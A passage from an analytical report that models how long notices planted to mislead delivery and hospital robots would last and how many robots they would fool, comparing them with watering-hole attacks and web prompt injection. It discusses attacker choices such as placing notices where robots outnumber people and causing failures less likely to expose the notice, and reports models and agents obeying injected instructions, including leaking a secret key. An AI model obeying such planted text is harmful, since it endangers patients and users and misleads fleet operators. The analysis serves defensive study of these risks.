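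How long a planted object stays also depends partly on chance. A maintenance worker in Sunnyvale, California, came across a skimmer after opening a pump, and investigators told CBS News it could have been there for days, weeks or even months. Even people who are looking can miss one. At one station, scans by Bhaskar and colleagues pointed to four skimmers, but the first inspection found none. More experienced officials searched again and found all four.

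A notice for robots has to be visible to a camera, so it can't be hidden inside a housing, and the longest times that skimmers stayed in place are a poor guide to how long it would last. Those times may be more relevant to a trap made of rearranged boxes, which stands in full view but gives people nothing to read. With both robots and card readers, one organization may be able to see a pattern that no single victim can. A card company can compare thefts from many customers, but in the hospital, the medicine company and the linen company would each see only their own robots' failures.

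### False road signs

Road signs are the closest match to the notice in the corridor, because they give instructions to whoever passes and a driver has only seconds to judge them. The longest-lived example was made by Richard Ankrom, an artist who had once got lost on a Los Angeles freeway because a sign didn't show his exit. 99% Invisible's *Guerrilla Public Service Redux* describes how he and a group of friends met early on 5 August 2001 to correct the sign. He had spent about three months studying the official colors, shapes and fonts, and he wore a hard hat and a high-visibility jacket for the job. According to Supercar Blondie's *Los Angeles artist created a fake road sign*, his addition stayed up for years and was discovered only because he leaked it to the press.

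Huge numbers of drivers must have passed that sign, but it was accurate and helped them find their exit, so none of them had reason to complain. A false notice that causes failures should attract attention sooner, though perhaps not from the people who obey it. A fake sign in Kelmscott, Western Australia, said drivers could turn left on a red light, and it looked official enough to fool local people. The Examiner's *Fake sign causes widespread confusion at notorious intersection* reported that the state's road agency promised to remove it the same day, but only after a newspaper had asked about it.

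People in authority can also fail to notice that a planted object is fake. On Staten Island, police officers were best placed to have a false no-left-turn sign removed, but they stopped and ticketed drivers who turned left. NBC New York's *Drivers Slapped With Real Tickets on Fake Traffic Sign* reports that one of those drivers had not seen the sign. Many of the others had lived in the area for years and turned left out of habit. In the hospital, a porter who believes the notice might similarly help a confused robot into the side room.

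Some road agencies check their signs on a schedule. After someone turned a sign upside down on a highway in New South Wales, the state's transport agency told the Bombala Times that it formally inspected the road once a week. If tampering is equally likely on any day and the inspector always notices it, weekly inspections find it after an average of three and a half days. In this case, the agency sent a crew because someone had reported the sign.

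### More people, more chances of removal

A busy place gives a false notice more readers, but a reader removes it only after noticing it, caring enough to act, and either having the authority to take it down or finding someone who has. Let $F$ be the foot traffic in people per hour, $n$ the share who notice the object, $c$ the share of those who decide to act, and $a$ the share of those who succeed. If each passer-by is an independent chance, the average time to removal by a passer-by is

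$$\frac{1}{F\,n\,c\,a}$$

The next table applies this to three places. All the inputs are invented, because nobody has measured them.

| Place | People per hour | Notice it | Decide to act | Succeed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed hospital corridor | 100 | 20% | 5% | 50% | 2 hours |
| Warehouse aisle | 4 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5 hours |
| Public sidewalk | 400 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 25 hours |

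In this example, the notice lasts five times as long on the sidewalk as in the warehouse aisle, even though the sidewalk has a hundred times as much foot traffic. Nearly everyone in the aisle works for the company and knows which signs belong there. Most people on the sidewalk are on their way somewhere else, and those who object may not know whom to tell. In March 2026, a resident of Buckinghamshire, England, complained on FixMyStreet that two unauthorized metal signs were still standing after two earlier reports, although the council had told the resident that it had fixed the problem (*Corner of New Road / Ferniefields Junction*, 2026).

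The time of day also matters. If foot traffic in the hospital corridor drops to five people an hour at night, the average time rises from 2 hours to 40, so a notice posted late in the evening will probably still be there in the morning, which is roughly what happened in Kelowna. In the warehouse, the time depends heavily on whether people enter the aisle. Where robots do all the picking, a notice could hang until the next repair or stock count, although an attacker would also find it harder to get in.

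The formula is too optimistic because the same nurses use the corridor every day, and a nurse who has walked past the notice ten times without questioning it is unlikely to question it on the eleventh. An object is therefore most likely to be removed early, when people first see it. One that survives its first few days may last much longer than average, which would help explain how Ankrom's sign could stay up for years.

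Studies of bystanders have mostly measured whether they fall for a planted object, not whether they report it. For *QRishing*, Vidas, Owusu and colleagues posted flyers, most with a QR code, at 139 places in and around a Pittsburgh university. Over four weeks the flyers drew 225 visits to the study's website, and most people who answered a survey there gave curiosity as their reason. The team checked each flyer weekly and replaced it if necessary, but doesn't report how many had disappeared. The German posters drew 51 scans on a campus of about 25,000 people. Geisler and colleagues didn't count passers-by, so people who didn't scan may have been suspicious, uninterested or unaware of the posters.

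In Pittsburgh, flyers at bus stops drew nearly seven visits each, compared with an average of 1.6 for all the flyers, probably because people waiting for a bus have time to look around. An attacker might hang a notice by an elevator because robots waiting there would have the most time to view it, but if people wait there too, they will also read it most attentively.

### Signs that robots can read and people overlook

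An attacker can't make a sign readable only to robots by shrinking it. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, as signs shrank, most models stopped obeying them before people had much trouble reading them. An inconspicuous design may also weaken the attack. A plain design did so in the drone-landing tests, although it worked well in the police-car task.

People can read a planted notice without suspecting it. An attacker could exploit this by writing the notice in a language that few people in the building know, since Burbano and colleagues found that their signs also worked in languages such as Spanish and Chinese. Staff in a hospital that puts up notices in several languages might assume the text was meant for patients, but the same text might stand out in a warehouse where every other sign is in English.

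A planted object probably attracts less suspicion if it looks official. On the German campus, a professionally designed poster that offered the chance of a voucher drew 38 scans, compared with 13 for a plain one. The voucher explains part of the difference, but in a separate survey, 44% of those who preferred the professional version gave its professional look as a reason. The Kelowna decals included part of a real payment company's logo.

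Looking official doesn't help a planted notice if people who know the place can see that it's wrong. In Alhambra, California, someone left fake parking tickets on at least five cars, accusing the owners of not moving them for street sweeping. Residents who knew the sweeping schedule were suspicious at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scammers leave fake parking tickets in Alhambra, police warn* (2024). The hospital notice has the same weakness, because anyone who works on the ward knows it's open. A false notice about the robots themselves, such as a new charging rule, would be safer for the attacker, since a nurse can't tell whether it's true and may regard it as the robot company's business. If hospitals start putting up real signs for robots, as the *LIBERO-VIFO* benchmark proposes, a false one will look less strange.

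Printed codes avoid the problem of human readers, because people can't read a QR code by eye and are poor at judging what it leads to. In *Scanned and Scammed*, Kowalewski, Lassak and colleagues found that only 13% of people recognized fraudulent payment requests that came through a QR code, compared with 46% when they entered the payment details by hand. The BT6 team used a printed code to make a robot dog run at a person, so at least one robot has acted on an instruction that bystanders couldn't read. Such a code would affect only robots that decode it, whereas a notice in plain words can affect any robot that reads text.

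## How many robots one object can reach

If the notice in the hospital corridor hangs for 24 hours and six robots pass it every hour, it could mislead a robot up to 144 times. Staff will probably find it sooner, because each load left in the side room gives them a reason to look for the cause. The total depends on how many robots pass, how many of them read text, and how soon their failures lead staff to the notice.

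### Traffic on sidewalks

The fleet sizes and delivery totals that companies publish don't show how many robots pass a particular spot, but researchers have counted them at Northern Arizona University. The delivery company Starship Technologies began operating there in 2019 with 30 robots. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues filmed ten busy paths on the campus for five days in autumn 2021 and counted the traffic around mealtimes. The quietest paths averaged about 9 robots an hour and the busiest 28, with an average of 16 across all ten. The highest count was 18 robots in 15 minutes.

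The team chose paths near places where many deliveries start or end, so most of the campus probably had less robot traffic. Even among these paths, the ones with the most robots were often not the ones with the most people. The path with the most pedestrians had about 975 an hour but only about 9 robots, while another had just 74 pedestrians and nearly 16 robots. An attacker would do better on the second path, where more robots would pass a planted object and fewer people could take it down.

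Campus fleets can now be much larger. According to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026), Ohio State University relies on 125 robots from the company Avride, which typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day, or 12 each. Suppose the service runs for 15 hours a day and one delivery in ten takes a robot past a certain spot, once on the way out and once on the way back. The traffic at that spot is then

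$$\frac{1{,}500 \times 0.1 \times 2}{15} = 20 \text{ robots an hour}$$

The 15 hours and the one in ten are guesses, but the result is within the range that Gehrke and colleagues counted. The result would drop sharply in the summer. Starship estimates that its campus robots had about seven months of work a year, which is a big part of why it is moving its American business toward groceries.

City sidewalks can have far less robot traffic. The City of West Hollywood (2024) recorded 2,100 trips by robots from the company Coco between January and November 2024, or about six a day, most of them in two areas. If half of these trips passed the same corner in both directions, robots would pass it about six times a day, or once every two hours over a 12-hour day.

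Parts of Los Angeles probably have more robot traffic now. Fisher (2026) reports in *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* that Serve Robotics has deployed 500 robots across 40 neighborhoods, an average of 12 or 13 in each. If each robot made 12 deliveries in a 12-hour day and one delivery in ten passed the same corner both ways, about 2.5 robots would pass that corner each hour. This estimate is probably too high, because city trips are likely to be longer than campus trips and not every robot works every day. Serve has deployed more than 2,000 robots in the United States since 2021, but an average of only 792, including hospital robots, were making deliveries in the second quarter of 2026 (Serve Robotics, 2026).

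A robot that stops at the curb before crossing a road has more time to see an object there than one that drives past. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 3,000 robots making over 125,000 road crossings a day, or about 42 per robot. The robots' routes determine how many of these happen at the same place.

Robots also sometimes arrive in groups. In late summer 2026, a group of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk after leaving their station for the day. The company told ABC7 San Francisco that an error had made several of them reroute at the same time (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). A notice on that stretch of sidewalk could have reached the whole group before anyone could react to the first failure.

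### Traffic in hospitals and warehouses

Hospital fleets are much smaller. Dartmouth Health's *Robots deployed at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center will provide faster, safer delivery* describes three robots that carry medicines from the pharmacy to new inpatient units. Houston Methodist's *Robots in the Pharmacy* introduces five at one of its hospitals. Both hospitals use Aethon's TUG robot. Diligent Robotics' design goal for the newer Moxi 2.0 is to allow 15 or more robots at one hospital, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

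The length of a typical task sets an upper limit on the traffic. According to The Robot Report, Moxi takes an average of 20 to 26 minutes per task, so a robot that works continuously can complete 2.3 to 3 tasks an hour. The table applies this rate to the three fleet sizes. It assumes that TUG robots work at about the same pace, that every task starts and ends at the pharmacy door, and that one task in ten uses a particular ward's corridor in both directions.

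| Robots in the hospital | Tasks per hour | Passes per hour in the ward corridor | Passes per hour at the pharmacy door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7–9 | 1.4–1.8 | 14–18 |
| 5 | 12–15 | 2.3–3.0 | 23–30 |
| 15 | 35–45 | 7–9 | 69–90 |

Real traffic would be lower because robots wait for orders and have to charge. Moxi 2.0, for example, can run for up to 18 hours a day. Where the object is placed matters as much as the size of the fleet. Robots could pass a notice at the pharmacy door of a hospital with three robots more often than one in a ward corridor of a hospital with 15, though pharmacy staff would also walk past it all day.

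How often robots pass a given spot in a warehouse is not established. If 100 robots each passed the same junction once every 100 minutes, for example, there would be 60 passes an hour.

### Where robots of several owners meet

GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) puts the number of robots on Chicago's sidewalks at about 100, all from Serve and Coco. A photograph from April 2026 shows two Coco robots parked beside a bus shelter that a Serve robot had damaged the month before, so both companies' robots use some of the same spots.

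Robots from three companies may share some sidewalks in Washington. In July 2026 the District Department of Transportation (2026) gave permits to Serve and Coco; Robot.com already had one. For its first three months, each operator may run up to 25 robots in zones of up to one square mile. The department didn't say in its announcement whether the zones overlap, but Serve and Coco both planned to work in the core of the city and deliver for Uber Eats. If they chose the same square mile, it could have up to 50 of their robots, in addition to any from Robot.com.

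On campuses, one robot company often replaces another. After Starship announced a change of plans in May 2026, Avride began taking over 21 of its former campuses. Nearly all the robots on a path may then change at once, and a notice that misled the old fleet may not affect the new one.

The number of hospitals that use robots from several companies, like the one in the corridor example, is not established. In *Is automation an afterthought in your hospital design?*, Aethon instead promotes a single fleet that can deliver linen at night and meals during the day. A hospital with such a fleet would have one owner or operator to warn, and probably one set of software for an attacker to mislead.

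### How many of the robots read text

The share of working robots that read text in their surroundings is unknown in all three settings. Many would be unaffected by a notice because they navigate using fixed software and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

*Robots make rounds*, an older article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes a TUG that travels to programmed destinations and uses dozens of sensors to avoid walls. Nothing in the description suggests that a written notice would change its route. Newer robots use more AI, but that doesn't establish that written notices can affect them. The Robot Report says Moxi 2.0 has ten times the computing power of the earlier version and an AI "world model" for navigation and tasks. GRASP Lab mentions cameras, laser sensors and AI in Coco's robots. Such systems could recognize a door or a pedestrian without passing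 the words on a sign to a planner.

People can also read signs on a robot's behalf. Both Serve and Coco employ remote operators who monitor the robots and help steer them. An operator who sees a false notice through the robot's camera might believe it and make the robot follow it, even if the robot can't read. The operator might also recognize the notice as false and report it.

### From passes to hits

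While the object is in place, it causes $\lambda s$ hits an hour on average, where $\lambda$ is the number of robots that pass per hour and $s$ is the probability that a passing robot counts as a hit. That probability is the chance that the robot sees the object at a usable size, multiplied by the chance that it then does what the attacker wants.

The object can disappear for two reasons. Someone may remove it for a reason unrelated to any hit, such as cleaning, which happens at a rate of $\mu$ per hour. Or a hit may lead someone to find and remove it, with probability $d$ for each hit. This second kind of removal happens at a rate of $\lambda s d$, so the average dwell time is

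$$T = \frac{1}{\mu + \lambda s d}$$

Multiplying the hits per hour by the average number of hours gives the expected number of hits:

$$H = \lambda s\,T = \frac{\lambda s}{\mu + \lambda s d}$$

This example uses invented values. Half of the passing robots become hits ($s = 0.5$), removal for unrelated reasons would take 24 hours on average ($\mu = 1/24$), and one hit in ten leads to removal ($d = 0.1$). The table shows the results for three levels of traffic, along with the hits the object would cause if nobody connected it with the failures ($d = 0$).

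| Robots per hour | Expected hits | Average dwell time | Expected hits if failures never exposed the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 14 hours | 7.2 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 2.9 hours | 72 |
| 60 | 9.9 | 20 minutes | 720 |

The estimate for West Hollywood is close to 0.6 robots an hour, and a ward corridor in a hospital with 15 robots might have about 6 an hour. The averages from Northern Arizona University were all below 60 an hour, although the rate there exceeded 60 during the busiest 15 minutes.

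With a hundred times as much traffic, the object causes only a little more than twice as many hits. To see why, write the formula as

$$H = \frac{1}{d} \times \frac{\lambda s d}{\mu + \lambda s d}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of cases in which a hit leads to the object's removal. It can't exceed 1, so $H$ can't exceed $1/d$, which is 10 in this example. Heavy traffic produces failures faster, but those failures also expose the object sooner. Similarly, when someone rolls a ten-sided die until it shows a one, rolling faster brings the end sooner, but the average number of rolls is still ten.

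The number of hits varies widely around the average. At 6 robots an hour, the object causes 6 or fewer hits about half the time and 20 or more about 10% of the time.

The ceiling also limits how much protection a fleet gains from robots that can't read. If only one in ten of the 6 robots passing each hour reads text, hits come a tenth as often. But the expected total falls only by about half, from 8.8 to 4.2, because the notice stays up longer when there are fewer failures to expose it. If one robot in a hundred reads text, the expected total is 0.7.

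### One notice and three owners

So far, a hit that exposes the object ends the attack for every robot. With several owners, that may not happen. Suppose the 6 robots an hour belong in equal parts to three companies, and a company that notices a failure withdraws its own robots from the corridor but neither removes the notice nor tells the others. Each company then has 2 robots an hour and can expect

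$$\frac{2 \times 0.5}{1/24 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 7.1 \text{ hits}$$

The three companies have about 21 hits in total, compared with 8.8 for a single owner with the same traffic. The total is higher because each company learns about the notice only from its own failures, not because the robots are easier to mislead.

For $k$ owners with equal shares of the traffic, the total is

$$H_k = \frac{\lambda s}{\mu + \lambda s d / k}$$

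Dividing the traffic among $k$ owners therefore has the same effect as dividing $d$ by $k$, and raises the ceiling from $1/d$ to $k/d$. With three owners, the ceiling is 30. The split matters most where traffic is heavy. At 60 robots an hour, it raises the expected total from 9.9 to 28.8. At 0.6 an hour, it raises the total only from 4.2 to 5.8, because the notice often comes down for some other reason before any owner notices a failure.

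The three companies in this example are unusually silent about failures. If a company that detects a failure gets the notice taken down half the time, and otherwise withdraws only its own robots, the expected total at 6 robots an hour drops from 21 to about 14.

Two accidents in Chicago show that companies may respond separately to similar crashes. On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot crashed through the glass of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot hit another shelter in a different neighborhood. Nobody had planted anything. Serve's chief executive said that three sensors had failed at once, while Coco blamed poor light and a remote operator who chose to steer through the shelter. In both cases, though, the glass was hard for the robot to detect. Serve then changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco gave its operators more training. Each change protects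 only one company's robots, and GRASP Lab reports no joint response, although videos of the crashes had spread so widely that both companies must have known about both accidents.

### The assumptions that matter most

The results depend heavily on $d$, the chance that a hit leads to removal. With one owner and 6 robots an hour, the expected number of hits is 1.9 if half of all hits lead to removal, but 42 if only one in a hundred does. An attacker can influence $d$ by choosing which failure to cause. Suppose a false detour delays a robot by two minutes and exposes the notice one time in a hundred, while a misplaced load takes up half an hour of staff time and exposes it half the time. The detours then waste about 84 minutes in total and the misplaced loads about 58, so the less noticeable attack does more harm.

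The values of $s$ and $\mu$ matter less in a busy place. A robot whose planner looks only every few seconds may miss the notice, so $s = 0.5$ could well be too high. At 6 robots an hour, reducing it to 0.3 lowers the expected number of hits only from 8.8 to 8.1. If $s$ stays at 0.5 but unrelated removal takes ten days on average instead of one, the number rises from 8.8 to 9.9. Both values matter much more at 0.6 robots an hour, where a cleaner or a passer-by often ends the attack.

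The ceiling also holds only if someone removes the object as soon as a hit exposes it. In practice, a nurse has to find the misplaced tray and someone has to work out what happened, while robots keep arriving. If the notice stays up for an hour after the hit that exposes it, the expected number of hits rises from 4.2 to 4.3 at 0.6 robots an hour, from 8.8 to 11.4 at 6, and from 9.9 to 38.8 at 60. With a delay, heavy traffic can push the total well above $1/d$. Robots that arrive in a group, like those on the Chicago sidewalk, cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

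Treating $s$ as an equal chance for every robot can make the expected total too high. In a fleet that runs a single model, for example, a notice could have a 50% chance of working on every robot and a 50% chance of working on none. At 6 robots an hour, it would cause either about 9.4 hits or none, an average of 4.7. The formula with $s = 0.5$ gives 8.8, nearly twice as many.

The formula counts only robots that pass the object, so its total leaves out robots that receive a false closure from a shared map.

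For some attacks, the expected number of hits is the wrong measure. If a robot leaves an urgent medicine in the wrong room, a patient may come to harm the first time it happens, and it is little comfort that the failure exposes the notice. What matters then is the probability of at least one hit:

$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = \frac{\lambda s}{\lambda s + \mu}$$

The value of $d$ no longer appears, because learning from a failure can't prevent the first one. With the values from the example, the probability is 88% at 0.6 robots an hour, 98.6% at 6 and 99.9% at 60. If the notice stays in place, the first hit comes after an average of 3 hours 20 minutes at the lowest traffic level, 20 minutes at the middle and 2 minutes at the highest.

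Faster removal helps mainly where robots are rare. If staff took the notice down after an average of two hours instead of 24, the probability of at least one hit would fall from 88% to 38% at 0.6 robots an hour, but only from 98.6% to 86% at 6 robots an hour.

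## How far the comparison with watering-hole attacks holds

A watering-hole attack is named after predators that wait where other animals come to drink. The attacker finds out which websites the intended victims use, breaks into one and waits for them to visit. The notice in the hospital corridor seems to work the same way, because the robots reach it on their own routes and the attacker needn't know who owns them. If the comparison holds, more than a decade of documented attacks on websites could help predict how planted objects will affect robots.

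### From a trusted website to an infected visitor

The attacker first chooses a website that the victims routinely visit for work. In late 2016 a Polish bank found malware that apparently came from the website of the country's financial regulator, which banks have reason to visit. The attacker then breaks into the chosen website and adds a small piece of code to its pages. When someone opens a page, the code makes their browser contact a server that the attacker controls.

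That server can filter visitors before attacking them, because a browser reveals details such as its version, language and device. In December 2012 the compromised website of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attacked only people who used Internet Explorer in one of five languages. Kaspersky's *Holy Water* (2020) describes more than ten sites, on subjects such as religion and charity, that attacked selected visitors in Asia from May 2019. Filtering also makes a researcher who opens the page less likely to find anything wrong.

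If the visitor passes the check, the server sends an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in the browser to run the attacker's program. The program installs malware, which can copy files, record keystrokes or wait for commands. Some attackers rely on the visitor instead of an exploit. APNIC's *Recent cases of watering hole attacks* (2025) describes a 2023 case in which a compromised media website made visitors' computers download a file, and the attack continued only if the visitor ran it. This version is closer to the notice in the corridor, which also works only if the robot acts on it.

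### Three campaigns

In 2012, the security company RSA investigated a campaign it called VOHO. The compromised sites silently sent visitors on to other sites, which tried to exploit a flaw in Java or in a Microsoft component. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The VOHO campaign*, RSA counted 32,160 of these visitors, from 730 organizations, and 3,934 of them downloaded files that indicated a successful exploit, a success rate of 12.2%. eWeek reported that RSA's Will Gragido considered this rate high because attacks of this kind typically succeed 5 to 10% of the time. The malware looked like an update for Microsoft or Symantec software and gave the attackers remote control of the computer.

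A later campaign against iPhones lasted much longer. Beer (2019), a member of Google's security team Project Zero, described a small collection of hacked websites that attacked every iPhone that visited them. The attackers used five chains of exploits, each taking control of a phone in several steps. Together the chains exploited 14 flaws and worked on almost every version of the iPhone's operating system from iOS 10 to the latest version of iOS 12. The malware could send the owner's messages, photos and location to the attackers in real time.

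Beer estimated that the sites had thousands of visitors a week and that the group had kept up its effort for at least two years. At 2,000 visitors a week, two years would bring about 208,000 visits, many of them by the same people. The success rate is unknown, so nobody can calculate from this how many phones were infected. Google reported the flaws to Apple on 1 February 2019, and Apple released a fix six days later.

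The most recent of the three campaigns used DarkSword, a set of iPhone exploits that several groups have adopted. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes how a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on compromised Ukrainian websites from at least December 2025 through March 2026. The attackers' server checked each phone's iOS version and chose a matching exploit. The malware then collected messages, location history, saved passwords and data from cryptocurrency wallets, and deleted crash reports that might have revealed the attack. Researchers at the security company Lookout told The Record that the theft took only minutes. Google's account gives no visitor numbers or success rate.

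### A hotel as the watering hole

The DarkHotel group, which security researchers described publicly in 2014, put malicious code on the servers of luxury hotels, mostly in Asia and the United States, and reached guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi. Its main targets were senior executives, including some in defense and electronics. The attackers offered selected guests a software update with a forged digital certificate that made it look genuine. Guests who accepted the update installed spyware. The attackers quickly stole passwords and documents, then erased their tools so that the victims wouldn't notice and change their passwords.

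Hotel guests from rival companies use a network that none of their employers controls, just as robots from two companies drive past corridor walls that belong to the hospital. But DarkHotel had to break into the hotel's computers, and it could single out one guest among hundreds. It also reached people through targeted emails and file-sharing networks.

The table compares both kinds of attack with a paper notice.

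| | Watering-hole website | DarkHotel | Notice in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How victims gather | They visit a site they already use | They stay at the hotel | Their routes lead past the notice |
| What the attacker compromises | A website | The hotel's network | No computer, only a spot on the wall |
| Selection of victims | By browser, language or device | Down to individual guests | Only through the place and the wording |
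| What stays on the victim | Usually malware | Spyware, until the attackers erase it | Usually nothing |
| Attacker's presence | None needed | None needed after the break-in | One visit to put it up |
| Changes from a distance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record of the attack | Altered code, server logs, traces on devices | Traces on servers and laptops | The notice itself, security video, robots' camera images |
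| How it ends | The site's owner removes the code, or a software maker fixes the flaw | The attackers leave, or the hotel cleans its servers | Someone takes the notice down |

### Where the two attacks are alike

In both kinds of attack, the attacker chooses a place once and doesn't have to find each victim, because the victims already go there regularly. This makes popular places valuable to attackers, whether they are a regulator's website or the pharmacy door that every medicine robot uses.

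VOHO also shows how an attack can harm many owners while each sees only a small part of the damage. Its 3,934 infections averaged about five for each of the 730 organizations. An organization with five infected computers would have had little reason to suspect a campaign of that size. Similarly, in the hospital, the medicine company and the linen company would each see only a few misplaced loads.

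The comparison holds only partly for trust. Infosecurity Magazine attributes VOHO's success partly to people visiting sites they have chosen "in a state of trust" and taking no extra precautions. A robot does not trust a corridor in this way, and no experiment with signs has compared a familiar place with an unfamiliar one. The trust comes from people instead. Robot makers may design robots to follow signs in the buildings where the robots work, and hospital staff may leave an official-looking sheet alone because they assume someone in charge put it up.

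Both attacks affect only some visitors. DarkSword worked only on certain versions of the iPhone's software, and a notice works only on robots that read text and act on it. The attacks differ in how the attacker deals with these differences among visitors.

### What the attacker gives up by using paper

A website can give each visitor a different attack, but a notice shows the same words to every robot. In the earlier example of two models with different weaknesses, a single notice misled only 50% of an evenly mixed group. A server that could recognize each robot's model would send it the text that works best on that model and mislead 90%. An attacker can address a notice to one fleet by name, as in the trial with the name Nova, but has to get the wording right before the first robot arrives.

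A nurse, a robot and a police officer in the corridor also all see the same notice, whereas a compromised site may show an ordinary page to someone who opens it on the wrong kind of phone. One photograph of the notice therefore gives investigators the whole text of the attack. It may not explain why a particular robot obeyed, since that depends on the robot's model, its orders and where it was standing.

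The person who taped up the notice gets no data back. To learn whether it worked, they would have to return to the corridor or hear about the failures from someone else. Attackers on the web can observe and adjust. One group used DarkSword on a fake Snapchat-themed site aimed at people in Saudi Arabia. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the attackers added a second exploit within days and a third later the same month, November 2025. Their code also contained a mistake that sent phones the exploit for iOS 18.7 whatever version they had. An attacker can correct such a mistake on a server for the next visitor, but would have to make another trip to correct one on a paper notice.

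This limit would not apply to some planted objects. An attacker could remotely change the text on an electronic display. If a printed code leads to a web page, like the fake payment codes on parking meters, an attacker could change the page without replacing the code. Such a code would affect only robots that open links, and how many do is unknown.

Phones infected by a hacked website may go on sending data after the site's owner removes the malicious code. A robot that has read a notice usually keeps nothing from it except a false entry in a map or memory. The difference is smaller for some watering-hole attacks, such as the Ukrainian campaign, whose malware stopped running once it had collected its data.

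### Web pages that give instructions to AI agents

A watering-hole attack normally uses a software flaw, while the notice uses words. AI agents that browse the web for their users are also vulnerable to words. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), such agents process everything on a page, including comments, forum posts and ads, so an attacker can manipulate them without injecting code into the site. Manipulating them with a comment on someone else's website is very much like taping up the notice.

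*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such pages are. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 instructions to AI systems on 9,676 of the archived pages, or about 8 pages in a million. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The search missed unfamiliar wordings and other languages, so the true number is higher.

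Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions in the archive themselves, whereas an outsider plants the corridor notice. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as companies that post job ads, and only 1.8% came from users, through comments and the like. Many of the operators wanted to keep AI systems from copying their content or to find out whether a visitor was a machine. The most common demand, with 8,469 cases, was for useless output such as random numbers. Only 13 cases were attempts to extract secrets.

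Google reached a similar view after scanning the public web, in results published in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and messages meant to guide AI systems or keep them away. The few malicious instructions were unsophisticated, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Some of the malicious pages are serious attempts at fraud. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text telling an AI ad checker to approve it. The researchers knew of no confirmed case of this working on a system in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two other campaigns, documented by the company Zscaler, in which attackers pushed their own pages up the search results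 so that agents would find them. One page posed as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service. The attackers in these two campaigns lured agents to a new place, whereas the person in the hospital uses a corridor where robots already go.

Instructions on web pages can also last. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of pages that carried instructions in an October 2025 archive. Of the pages they found, 93% had already carried instructions three months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures probably overstate how long a typical instruction survives, because the search began with instructions still in place and missed any that had already been removed. In January 2026, the team reopened pages that had instructions in their main text and found that about 34% of those instructions were gone, although some sites may have shown the team's automated browser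 a different page.

Concealment probably helps the instructions on web pages last. About 87% of all the instructions were invisible to people, for example because they were in parts of the page that browsers don't display or in text the same color as the background. A robot's camera captures only what is visible on the wall, so a paper notice can't use most of these methods. It has to last where staff can see it, like the false road signs and parking stickers.

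### Crude instructions in the wild and designed ones in the laboratory

The web study tested instructions that people had actually put in web pages, and research on robots has no equivalent test. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of these instructions, kept them in their original pages, and asked 13 models to summarize each page. They gave every model each page in four forms, from plain text to the web server's full response, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models obeyed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text.

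These rates are far below those in most experiments with signs. GPT-4o obeyed between 71% and 92% of the signs that Burbano and colleagues had designed to work across many views. The main reason may be that researchers choose their words by testing them on models, while most website owners apparently copy a stock phrase. In the web study, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions found. The tasks also differ, since a model has less reason to follow directions when writing a summary than when looking for somewhere to land. Still, a notice by someone who hasn't tested the wording could work much less often than the laboratory rates suggest.

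Across all models, instructions succeeded in 3.9% of runs when the model was given the page as plain text and 1.1% when it was given the HTML, the code that also contains the page's layout. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the code, which shows the model that the text was hidden or separate from the article. Long pages also caused many models to fail altogether, which lowers the rate for HTML without making those models safer. A photograph of a corridor contains no code showing who put up which sheet. If Khodayari and colleagues' explanation is right, a robot's model is in roughly the same position as a model given plain text, although nobody has tested this comparison.

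In six runs the model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway. Similarly, the robot planners in the table-sorting experiment mentioned the note in nearly all the successful attacks.

An attacker can also make a web page target only certain visitors, which makes it more like a watering hole and less like a notice. For *A Whole New World* (2025), Zychlinski built a site that recognized AI agents by signs such as the software controlling the browser. It showed people ordinary documentation but showed agents a page that required a secret key from the user's computer. The attack succeeded against all three models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though this was one small experiment with one coding tool. Some browsing agents, however, can't be told apart from people by their network address and browser identification alone, according to *FP-Agent* (2026).

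A hidden web page is therefore more like the attack on robots in how it affects the victim. Both put words in front of a model, can work on models from several developers, and don't need to install anything. The classic watering hole is more similar in how the attacker finds victims, since most of the instructions on the web sit on the writer's own site. A comment that an outsider leaves on a popular page is similar in both ways, but such comments were rare in the web study. Even that comparison doesn't account for people near the robot, such as a nurse, who can read the notice too.

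### Correct and misleading predictions

As with watering-hole attacks, a careful attacker will choose a busy place, one object may harm several owners, and whoever runs the place can stop new harm to all of them. A hospital that removes the notice protects the linen company even if the company never learns the notice was there, just as cleaning a hacked website protects its future visitors.

It is misleading about scale, which depends heavily on $d$, the chance that a hit leads to the object's removal. Watering-hole attackers try to keep $d$ close to zero, because a victim who notices nothing has no reason to raise the alarm. VOHO's 3,934 successes suggest how low it can be. If each success had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the campaign, the chance of getting that far without discovery would have been

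$$(1-0.001)^{3934} \approx 0.02$$

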